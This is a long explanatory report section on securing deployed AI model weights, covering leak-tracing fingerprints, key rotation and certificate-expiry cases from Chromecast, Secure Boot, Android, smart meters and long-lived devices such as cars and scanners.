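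Other researchers have begun to test whether marks on generative models survive when users pool their copies. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that averaging defeats many current marks for image generators, because the averaged copy doesn't reliably match any of the leakers, and proposes a countermeasure. For language models, *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a mark that withstood both averaging and an attack in which users paste together parts of their copies.

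*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) gives each licensee of a language model a different mark. It covers mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialist sub-networks and use only a few for each word. The owner could still read the mark after an attack designed to make the model unlearn it. But for a mark of a given length, adding licensees reduced the size of the largest group of leakers the owner could trace. An owner with 1,000 customers therefore needs a longer mark than an owner with ten, even if the number of likely leakers is the same.

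### How a leaker can remove a mark

A model's mark often survives ordinary changes to the model. In the ZK-Trace experiments, marks in the rescaling numbers survived rounding, pruning and 100 further passes of training. BlackCATT's server still usually identified groups of three on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100 after the groups had pruned and retrained their averaged model.

An attacker who tries to remove the mark is more dangerous. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports attacks that defeated several published marks with little loss of quality, in one case just by filtering out questions that didn't read like natural text.

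Distillation, training a new model to imitate the old one's answers, erased ZK-Trace's first mark because the new model has entirely new weights. The copies were about 80% accurate, compared with 93.4% on the satellite data and 84.9% on CIFAR-10 before the attack. The second mark survived only when the new model imitated the old one's internal signals as well as its answers. For a large language model, distillation takes far more money and time than averaging two files, so marks may still help identify leakers who have little of either.

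Karim and colleagues also tried to overwrite both of a leaker's marks at once. The leaker escaped in 5 of 20 runs, and with twice as much computing, in all 20. With four times as much, the leaker overshot, and the distorted marks revealed the tampering every time. A real leaker can't see the owner's score, so they wouldn't know when to stop.

### Whose copy it was, and who leaked it

A mark identifies the customer who received a copy, but that customer is not always the one who leaked it. If a thief breaks into customer 12's server and publishes the weights, the mark is the same as if customer 12 had published them. The owner needs other evidence, such as access records or a broken seal on the server cabinet, before accusing the customer of anything worse than poor security.

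The leak could also have come from the owner's side. Karim and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a leak by a station from a leak by the server that made the station's copy. An owner can reduce this doubt by deleting each marked copy after delivery and keeping only the list of marks. The list needs protection too, because anyone with the list and the original model could make a copy that incriminates any customer.

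Even so, the mark lets the owner examine one site instead of 1,000, revoke that deployment's keys and withhold the next version from it. If the thief publishes the weights without a model key, the mark is the only link back to the customer.

None of this works if the thief keeps the model private, because the owner then has no file to examine and no service to query. The owner may never learn of the theft.

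### Deterrence and prevention

Marks can prevent some leaks if customers know their copies are marked. Suppose a customer could sell the weights for $1 million, but would owe the owner $5 million if the mark identified it as the leaker. Leaking would lose money on average if the chance of being caught exceeded 20%, so a mark can be worth having even if it misses many leaks. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues note that researchers often consider marks a sufficient deterrent even with a miss rate of about half, since leakers can't work out beforehand how likely they are to be caught.

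The penalty has to come from the contract with the customer, because the owner's rights against everyone else are less certain. On the page for the larger miqu model, wolfram argues that nobody holds copyright in weights and that anyone who has the files may use them. This is the opinion of someone distributing a leaked model, not a court ruling, but a claim for breach of contract doesn't depend on whether weights are covered by copyright.

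The miqu leaker was an employee who apparently gave the model away for nothing. A contract penalty would have fallen on the employer, which might then have supervised its staff more closely. The penalty would not necessarily have deterred the employee, and it would not have deterred an outside thief.

The earlier example of 1,000 deployments, with a 63% chance of at least one leak a year, gives a rough comparison with prevention. Suppose half of the thefts are deliberate leaks by customers, and marks deter 80% of those. The chance at each deployment falls from 0.1% to 0.06%, and the chance of a leak somewhere to

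1 − 0.9994^1000 ≈ 45%

Hardware that stops nine in ten thefts, whoever commits them, reduces the risk to 9.5%. Hardware and deterrence together reduce it to about 6%. The shares are invented, but deterrence can remove at most the risk from people who fear being identified.

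## Keys in devices used for ten years or more: Chromecast, Secure Boot and Android

Cars, hospital scanners and electricity meters often stay in use for 10 or 15 years, and a model owner may send them dozens of new versions of the model in that time. A thief who steals a key early in a device's life can open all of those versions if the key never changes. But replacing keys in old devices is difficult, and some devices have stopped working before they wore out because a certificate expired.

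### How much rotation saves

Suppose a device keeps the same key for 15 years of use. A thief who takes the key at a random moment can use it for half that time on average, or 7.5 years. If the model has four new versions a year, that period covers 30 future versions. If the owner replaces the key every 90 days, the average falls to 45 days.

| When the owner replaces the key | Average time a stolen key still opens new files | Future versions it opens on average |
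|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.5 years | 30 |
| Every two years | 1 year | 4 |
| Every 90 days, regardless of releases | 45 days | about 0.5 |
| Just before each quarterly release | about 45 days | 0 |

The last two rows show that the timing of key changes matters as well as their frequency. If the owner installs a new key just before encrypting each version, a key stolen between releases can't decrypt any later version.

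Real thefts don't happen at random times. A thief who buys a new device and takes six months to extract a fixed key with a 15-year lifetime has 14.5 years left to use it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, thieves steal about one key a year. With fixed keys, about 15 stolen keys would still work after 15 years. With replacement every 90 days, a stolen key works for an average of 45 days, so the average number working at any moment is 45 ÷ 365, or about 0.12.

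### When a new key doesn't help

Rotation shuts out only a thief who has lost access to the device. A thief who left a program running on it may be able to read the next key too. In a design like *Tessera*, a thief who has the private key from the chip's fuses can also read the next key, because the private key unwraps every new model key.

The new key also must not depend on the stolen one. Suppose the owner sends the second key encrypted with the first:

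C = Encrypt(K_1, K_2)

A thief who has K_1 and records C can decrypt K_2, then use it to decrypt K_3, and so on for the rest of the device's life. Computing each key from the previous one, as K_2 = KDF(K_1, "2"), has the same flaw.

One solution is a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which the device and the owner create a shared secret from new random numbers. For example, suppose everyone knows the base 2 and the divisor 11. The device secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder of 2³ ÷ 11, which is 8. The owner secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder of 2⁴ ÷ 11, which is 5. The device then divides 5³ by 11, the owner divides 8⁴ by 11, and both get a remainder of 4, which is their shared secret. Even a thief who has K_1 and sees the 8 and the 5 has to work out one of the secret numbers, which is infeasible when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

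A thief who can alter the messages could still pose as the device if K_1 is the device's only proof of identity, so the chip's identity key should sign the exchange.

As with the AACS discs, a new key doesn't protect files that a thief could already open. If an owner replaces a key for the first time after five years, a thief who kept the files can still open the 20 versions encrypted with the old key.

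### Chromecast: an expired certificate

Google's Chromecast plays video from a phone on a television, after Google's software checks that the device is genuine. Each Chromecast has its own key pair and certificate, but all devices of a model depend on a shared certificate higher up the chain. Cluley (2025) reported in *Chromecast chaos* that the shared certificate for two older models, the second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, expired on 9 March 2025, after ten years. Owners then saw a message that their device was untrusted.

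Separate keys didn't limit the Chromecast outage because all the devices relied on the same expired certificate. Nobody had stolen a key, and the devices' own keys were as secure as before. Unofficial apps such as VLC still worked, according to Slashdot's *As Chromecast outage drags on, fix could be days to weeks away*.

Many owners tried a factory reset, which made the problem harder to repair. Google (2025) posted on its support forum on 10 March, asking people not to reset their devices. It began sending out a firmware fix on 13 March and expected it to reach everyone the next day. Devices that people had reset also needed a new version of the Google Home app before their owners could set them up again. That version reached all users on 20 March, 11 days after the certificate expired.

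Tom Hebb, an engineer who had studied Chromecasts, expected a fix to take more than a month. He thought Google would have to change the apps or replace the key pairs in the devices. CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices* (2025) reports that a user found a simpler solution in the update, a new certificate for the same key that is valid until 2045. A certificate identifies the owner of a public key and gives the date until which others should trust it. If the key is still secure, the certificate's issuer can sign a new one with a later date, and everything signed with that key remains valid.

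The fix worked because Google could still update these devices. Google has ended software updates for the first-generation Chromecast, so a similar failure on that device would be harder to repair.

A model owner could cause the same kind of outage if its key broker relies on a certificate that expires too early. The weights and the devices' keys would be intact, but every device that needed to request the model key would fail on the same day.

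### Secure Boot: 15-year-old certificates

Secure Boot makes a PC check the signatures on software that loads before Windows. The PC checks them against certificates in its firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. According to Microsoft (2025), all Windows devices since the feature's introduction have carried the same set of Microsoft certificates. This sharing is safer than Siemens' shared private key because the certificates contain only public keys, which a thief who opens a PC can't use to sign anything.

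The three original certificates date from 2011 and expired on 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026. PCs without the replacements still start and install ordinary updates. But Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that these PCs no longer receive new protection for the start-up process, including blocks on software with newly discovered flaws. This is better than failing to start, but an owner may not notice that the PC's protection is getting worse.

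Microsoft made replacement certificates in 2023 and included them in Windows updates from 13 May 2025, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025). Installing them took more than a normal update because Windows had to change the firmware's settings. In its troubleshooting guide, Microsoft (2026) describes the order:

1. Windows adds the new certificates to the firmware's list of trusted signers.
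2. It installs a new key that authorises later changes to that list and to the list of blocked software.
3. It installs a Windows boot manager signed with one of the new certificates.

Windows starts each step only after the previous one has succeeded, and it retries every 12 hours. If it installed the new boot manager first, the firmware might reject it and the PC wouldn't start.

For the second step, the PC manufacturer must sign Microsoft's new key with its own platform key, which ranks above Microsoft's keys. If the manufacturer hasn't done so, Windows can't complete the replacement, and Microsoft offers the owner no supported way to do it by hand.

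Some older machines therefore can't complete this step. In March 2026, an administrator wrote on Microsoft's forum that two Dell workstations, a T5610 and a T5810, had failed at it and that Dell would issue no more firmware for them. Another forum participant suggested that a manufacturer may also have lost its private platform key. The Lenovo PCs under discussion had keys on Microsoft's list of submissions, so that was probably not their problem. But a manufacturer that loses the key can't authorise the change automatically.

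Unsupported Windows versions don't get the certificates either. TechRadar's *Microsoft's Secure Boot replacements could be bad news for Windows 10 users* (2026) put Windows 10 at 36% of Windows PCs in January 2026. Those PCs could get the certificates only if their owners had signed up for extended updates, so the share that missed out was below 36%, but probably still large.

Faulty firmware stopped other replacements. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026) reports that Microsoft paused the change on certain machines while it worked with manufacturers. An administrator of more than 7,000 HP laptops found in testing that forcing the change made the laptops prompt for a disk recovery key, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026). One of the site's writers gave up on a desktop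 PC's firmware and replaced its motherboard.

Being offline caused less trouble. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) reports that a PC left on a shelf for months gets the new certificates when it next connects to Windows Update. Microsoft had kept a way to update devices that missed the deadline.

A factory reset can undo the update here too. If the firmware's defaults contain only the old certificates, resetting the firmware removes the new ones. The PC then can't start the new boot manager until the owner restores a certificate from a USB drive.

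### Android: one key for 100,000 phones

Android phones can attest to their condition much as servers do. A banking app, or an app that downloads an AI model, can request a signed report on the phone's software and keys. In the original system, the factory installed the same signing key in many phones. Android's compatibility rules suggested using each key for at least 100,000 phones of the same model.

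Google required this sharing for privacy. If each phone signed with its own permanent key, apps could use the key to recognise and track the phone. With a shared key, an app learns only that the report came from one of the phones in the batch.

If someone extracts the key from one phone, though, they can sign false reports that look as if they came from any phone in the batch. Google can revoke the key, and apps that check the revocation list will reject it. But the other 99,999 phones then fail the same check, and their owners can't fix this by changing a password or resetting the phone, because the factory installed the key.

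A model owner would have to either accept the batch, which would let the thief keep asking for model keys, or reject it, which could cut off 99,999 honest customers. Enrolling each server by its own attestation key limits the damage from one stolen key, but the owner can't do the same for these phones because every phone in the batch has the same attestation key.

Google announced a replacement in 2022, optional in Android 12 and mandatory for phones launched with Android 13. Each phone creates its own key pair, and the factory sends only the public key to Google. The phone later generates attestation keys and asks Google's servers to issue short-lived certificates for them. Different apps get different keys, so apps can't use the keys to track the phone.

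If someone steals a phone's secret, Google can stop certifying that phone without affecting the others. Even if nobody notices the theft of a single attestation key, its certificate soon expires. The disadvantage is that a phone must connect to Google from time to time to get new certificates, which it didn't have to do with a factory key. The change also came too late for many older phones, which keep their factory keys for as long as people use them.

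| | Chromecast | Secure Boot | Android batch key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was stolen or expired | One certificate expired | Three certificates expired | A thief extracts a key from one phone |
| What it affected | All devices of two models | New start-up protection on PCs without the replacements | Trust in reports from the whole batch |
| How to replace or withdraw it | A new certificate in a firmware update | New certificates, with the manufacturer's approval | Revoke the key, which also blocks the honest phones |
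| How long that took | About 5 days for most devices, 11 after a reset | More than a year, and never on some PCs | Quick to revoke, but old phones may never get a new key |

The Chromecast certificate expired too early, and a stolen Android batch key lasts too long. An owner can avoid both problems with short-lived keys, but only if the devices can renew them reliably.

### Keys in fuses

Manufacturers put keys in fuses because software can't overwrite them. A fuse starts as 0, and the factory can permanently change it to 1. If a four-bit key is 0110, someone could change it to 0111 or 1111, but never to 0010. Some chips have spare fuses for a few more keys, but once those are used, the owner needs a new chip to change the key.

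Fixing a key permanently in hardware protects it while it is sound, but also keeps it in use after it is stolen. Intel's Boot Guard uses a hash in fuses to check which key signed a PC's first start-up software. In 2023, private signing keys leaked from the PC maker MSI, so anyone with a leaked key could sign start-up software that the affected PCs would accept. According to a presentation at UEFI DevCon (2025), devices were still vulnerable years later because nobody could change the hash in their hardware.

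A model owner can reduce this risk by using the fused key only to prove the chip's identity and to install other keys, which the owner can replace. Thieves get fewer chances to steal a key that the device uses once a year than one it uses for every query.

### When the algorithm gets too old

A key can also become unsafe without anyone stealing it. RSA and elliptic curves, the most common methods for public and private keys, depend on calculations that a large enough quantum computer could reverse. In a draft plan from November 2024, NIST proposed to deprecate the weaker versions, including 2,048-bit RSA, after 2030 and to disallow both methods entirely after 2035. Users may keep using a deprecated version but have to accept the risk. The plan is for US government systems, though many companies follow NIST's standards.

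A car sold in 2027 and driven for 15 years would be in use until 2042, seven years after the proposed end date. If its chip stores an RSA key in fuses, as in *Tessera*, the manufacturer can't switch to a newer method without replacing the chip or finding another way to deliver keys.

Separate keys would give little protection against someone with such a quantum computer. The owner of a *Tessera* model keeps a list of every chip's public key, which is normally harmless. But the quantum computer could compute each private key from its public key, so an attacker who had the list could get every private key. An attacker could also save wrapped model keys today and unwrap them later. By then the old model might have little commercial value, but a newer version whose keys were wrapped the same way would be at risk.

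NIST's list of algorithms to be retired does not include symmetric encryption such as 256-bit AES, in which both sides have the same secret. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* uses a symmetric key-derivation key in the fuses, so its model encryption would be less exposed to quantum attacks. But the device also uses a fused public key to check the signature on its start-up software. An attacker who could forge that signature might start a program that requests the model key. The paper excludes quantum attacks from its security claims.

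PC owners will have to replace their certificates again for the same reason. *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026* (Hicks, 2025) notes in a November 2026 update that Microsoft has published requirements for Secure Boot certificates that can resist quantum computers. *Windows Update could stop working on some PCs in 2027* (Huculak, 2026) reports that the certificates for Windows Update expire before that replacement, in May and June 2027.

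### How long NIST would keep a key

The 2020 edition of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* suggests key lifetimes much shorter than 15 years. Barker and Barker's 2025 draft is meant to replace that edition.

| Type of key | Suggested lifetime in the 2020 edition | Example in a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric key that derives others | About 1 year | A master key |
| Symmetric key that encrypts data | Up to 2 years for encrypting, then up to 3 more for decrypting | A model key |
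| Symmetric key that wraps others | Up to 2 years for wrapping, then up to 3 more for unwrapping | A deployment's wrapping key |
| Private key that unwraps others | Up to 2 years | The RSA key in a *Tessera* chip |
| Private key that proves identity | 1 to 2 years | A chip's identity key |

The separate limits for encrypting and decrypting suit a model because its owner can stop encrypting new versions with a key after two years, while devices keep that key to decrypt the version they already have.

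A fused key that lasts 15 years is far outside these ranges. A key that never leaves a well-protected chip may reasonably last longer than one on an office server. But the customer has the chip on site for all 15 years, and researchers may find new ways to attack it in that time.

The suggestion for master keys is easier to follow, because changing a master key doesn't require any work on devices already sold. A manufacturer can use a new one for each year's production, so that a thief who steals the 2028 master key can't compute the keys of devices from 2027 or 2029.

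### How long manufacturers must provide updates in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of connected products to deal with security flaws for a stated support period. This period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, and should be longer if they are likely to use it for longer. Manufacturers must also keep each security update available for at least ten years after issuing it, or until support ends if that is later.

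The act entered into force in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, but the support-period duty doesn't apply until 11 December 2027. The act doesn't set a schedule for replacing keys. It will affect them mainly by requiring manufacturers to plan for repairs over a product's expected life, which is hard if a stolen key is stored in fuses.

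The act excludes most cars and medical devices, two of the longest-lived types of device, because they come under their own EU safety rules. An owner who supplies a model for a hospital scanner therefore can't assume the act will require the manufacturer to keep its key service running for 15 years. The contract has to say who will run the service, who keeps the signing keys and what happens if either company closes.

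### Smart meters: one key per household

Electricity companies manage very large numbers of smart meters, which customers keep for many years. *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (Shakiba, Ghaeini and Dorri Nogoorani, October 2026) describes a system in which each meter has its own symmetric key. The factory stores one copy in the meter's protected hardware and registers the other with the electricity company.

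To check a meter, the company sends it a random number and the time. The meter computes a single hash from its settings, software version and other records, then uses its key to combine that hash with the random number. The company does the same calculation with its own copies. If the results differ, the company blocks the meter, repeats the check later and sends someone to inspect the meter if it keeps failing.

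The company can also replace keys periodically and block any meter it retires or believes a thief has compromised. Because each meter has its own key, this doesn't affect neighbouring meters. But Shakiba and colleagues don't say how often to replace the keys or how to deliver new ones, and they tested attestation but not key replacement. In their tests on a simulated device, a check took about 4 seconds with 128 records and 27 seconds with 1,024.

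Replacing the keys needn't be a heavy load. With a million meters and a new key for each every 90 days, the company would replace about 11,100 keys a day, or eight a minute. Meters that it can't reach are harder to handle. If 1% are offline when their turn comes, 10,000 households will still have old keys. Blocking them all would punish people for a bad connection, and accepting old keys indefinitely would defeat the purpose of replacing them. The company could accept an old key only for a limited time and only for installing a new one, although a thief who has the old key could then try to install a new one too.

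The design uses symmetric keys because public-key calculations need more memory and energy. This choice also means that NIST's retirement of RSA and elliptic curves doesn't affect the meters. But the company has to store every meter's secret, so its database is as valuable to a thief as a master key.

### A model in a car or a hospital scanner

Suppose a company supplies an AI model for a car or a scanner, updates it every quarter and expects the device to last 15 years. That makes 60 versions. The company could give the device an identity key stored in fuses, a replaceable wrapping key, and a new model key for each version.

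For each update, the device and the company would first agree on a new wrapping key through a fresh key exchange, in which the device uses its identity key to prove which device it is. The company would confirm that the new key works, use it to wrap the model key for the new version, and send the encrypted weights. The device would delete the old keys only after the new version had started successfully. This follows the order Microsoft used for Secure Boot, where Windows installs the new certificate before anything that depends on it.

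A car that spends eight months in a garage misses two or three updates. When it reconnects, it can prove its identity, get a new wrapping key and go straight to the latest version. The company shouldn't refuse the car just because its wrapping key is old.

The model should usually keep working while the car is offline. If an expired key disabled a model that helps with braking or helps doctors read scans, the harm could far exceed the loss from a stolen copy. In such cases, the company could let expired keys block new versions of the model but not the current one, much as PCs with expired Secure Boot certificates still start. A strict lease would give the company more control over a thief, but it is suitable only if the device can do its essential work safely without the model.

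A certificate shared by all units of a device needs to last for the whole period of sale and use, unless the manufacturer has a tested way to replace it. If a manufacturer sells a scanner for five years and each one lasts 15, the certificate has to last at least 20 years. A ten-year certificate issued at launch would expire when the last scanners sold were only five years old. The manufacturer should test the replacement on a scanner that has been offline for years and on a newly reset one.

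The owner will probably reset the device before selling it. The reset shouldn't restore an expired certificate or an old wrapping key, but it must delete any version of the model that the company trained on the first hospital's records. The company should then register the new owner and install a new wrapping key, in case the previous owner copied the old one.

If the previous owner extracted the identity key from the fuses, a new wrapping key won't be enough. The company can revoke the identity key, but the buyer will then stop getting updates for a device they bought honestly. The company could offer that buyer a new security chip, which costs much less for one car than for a whole product line.
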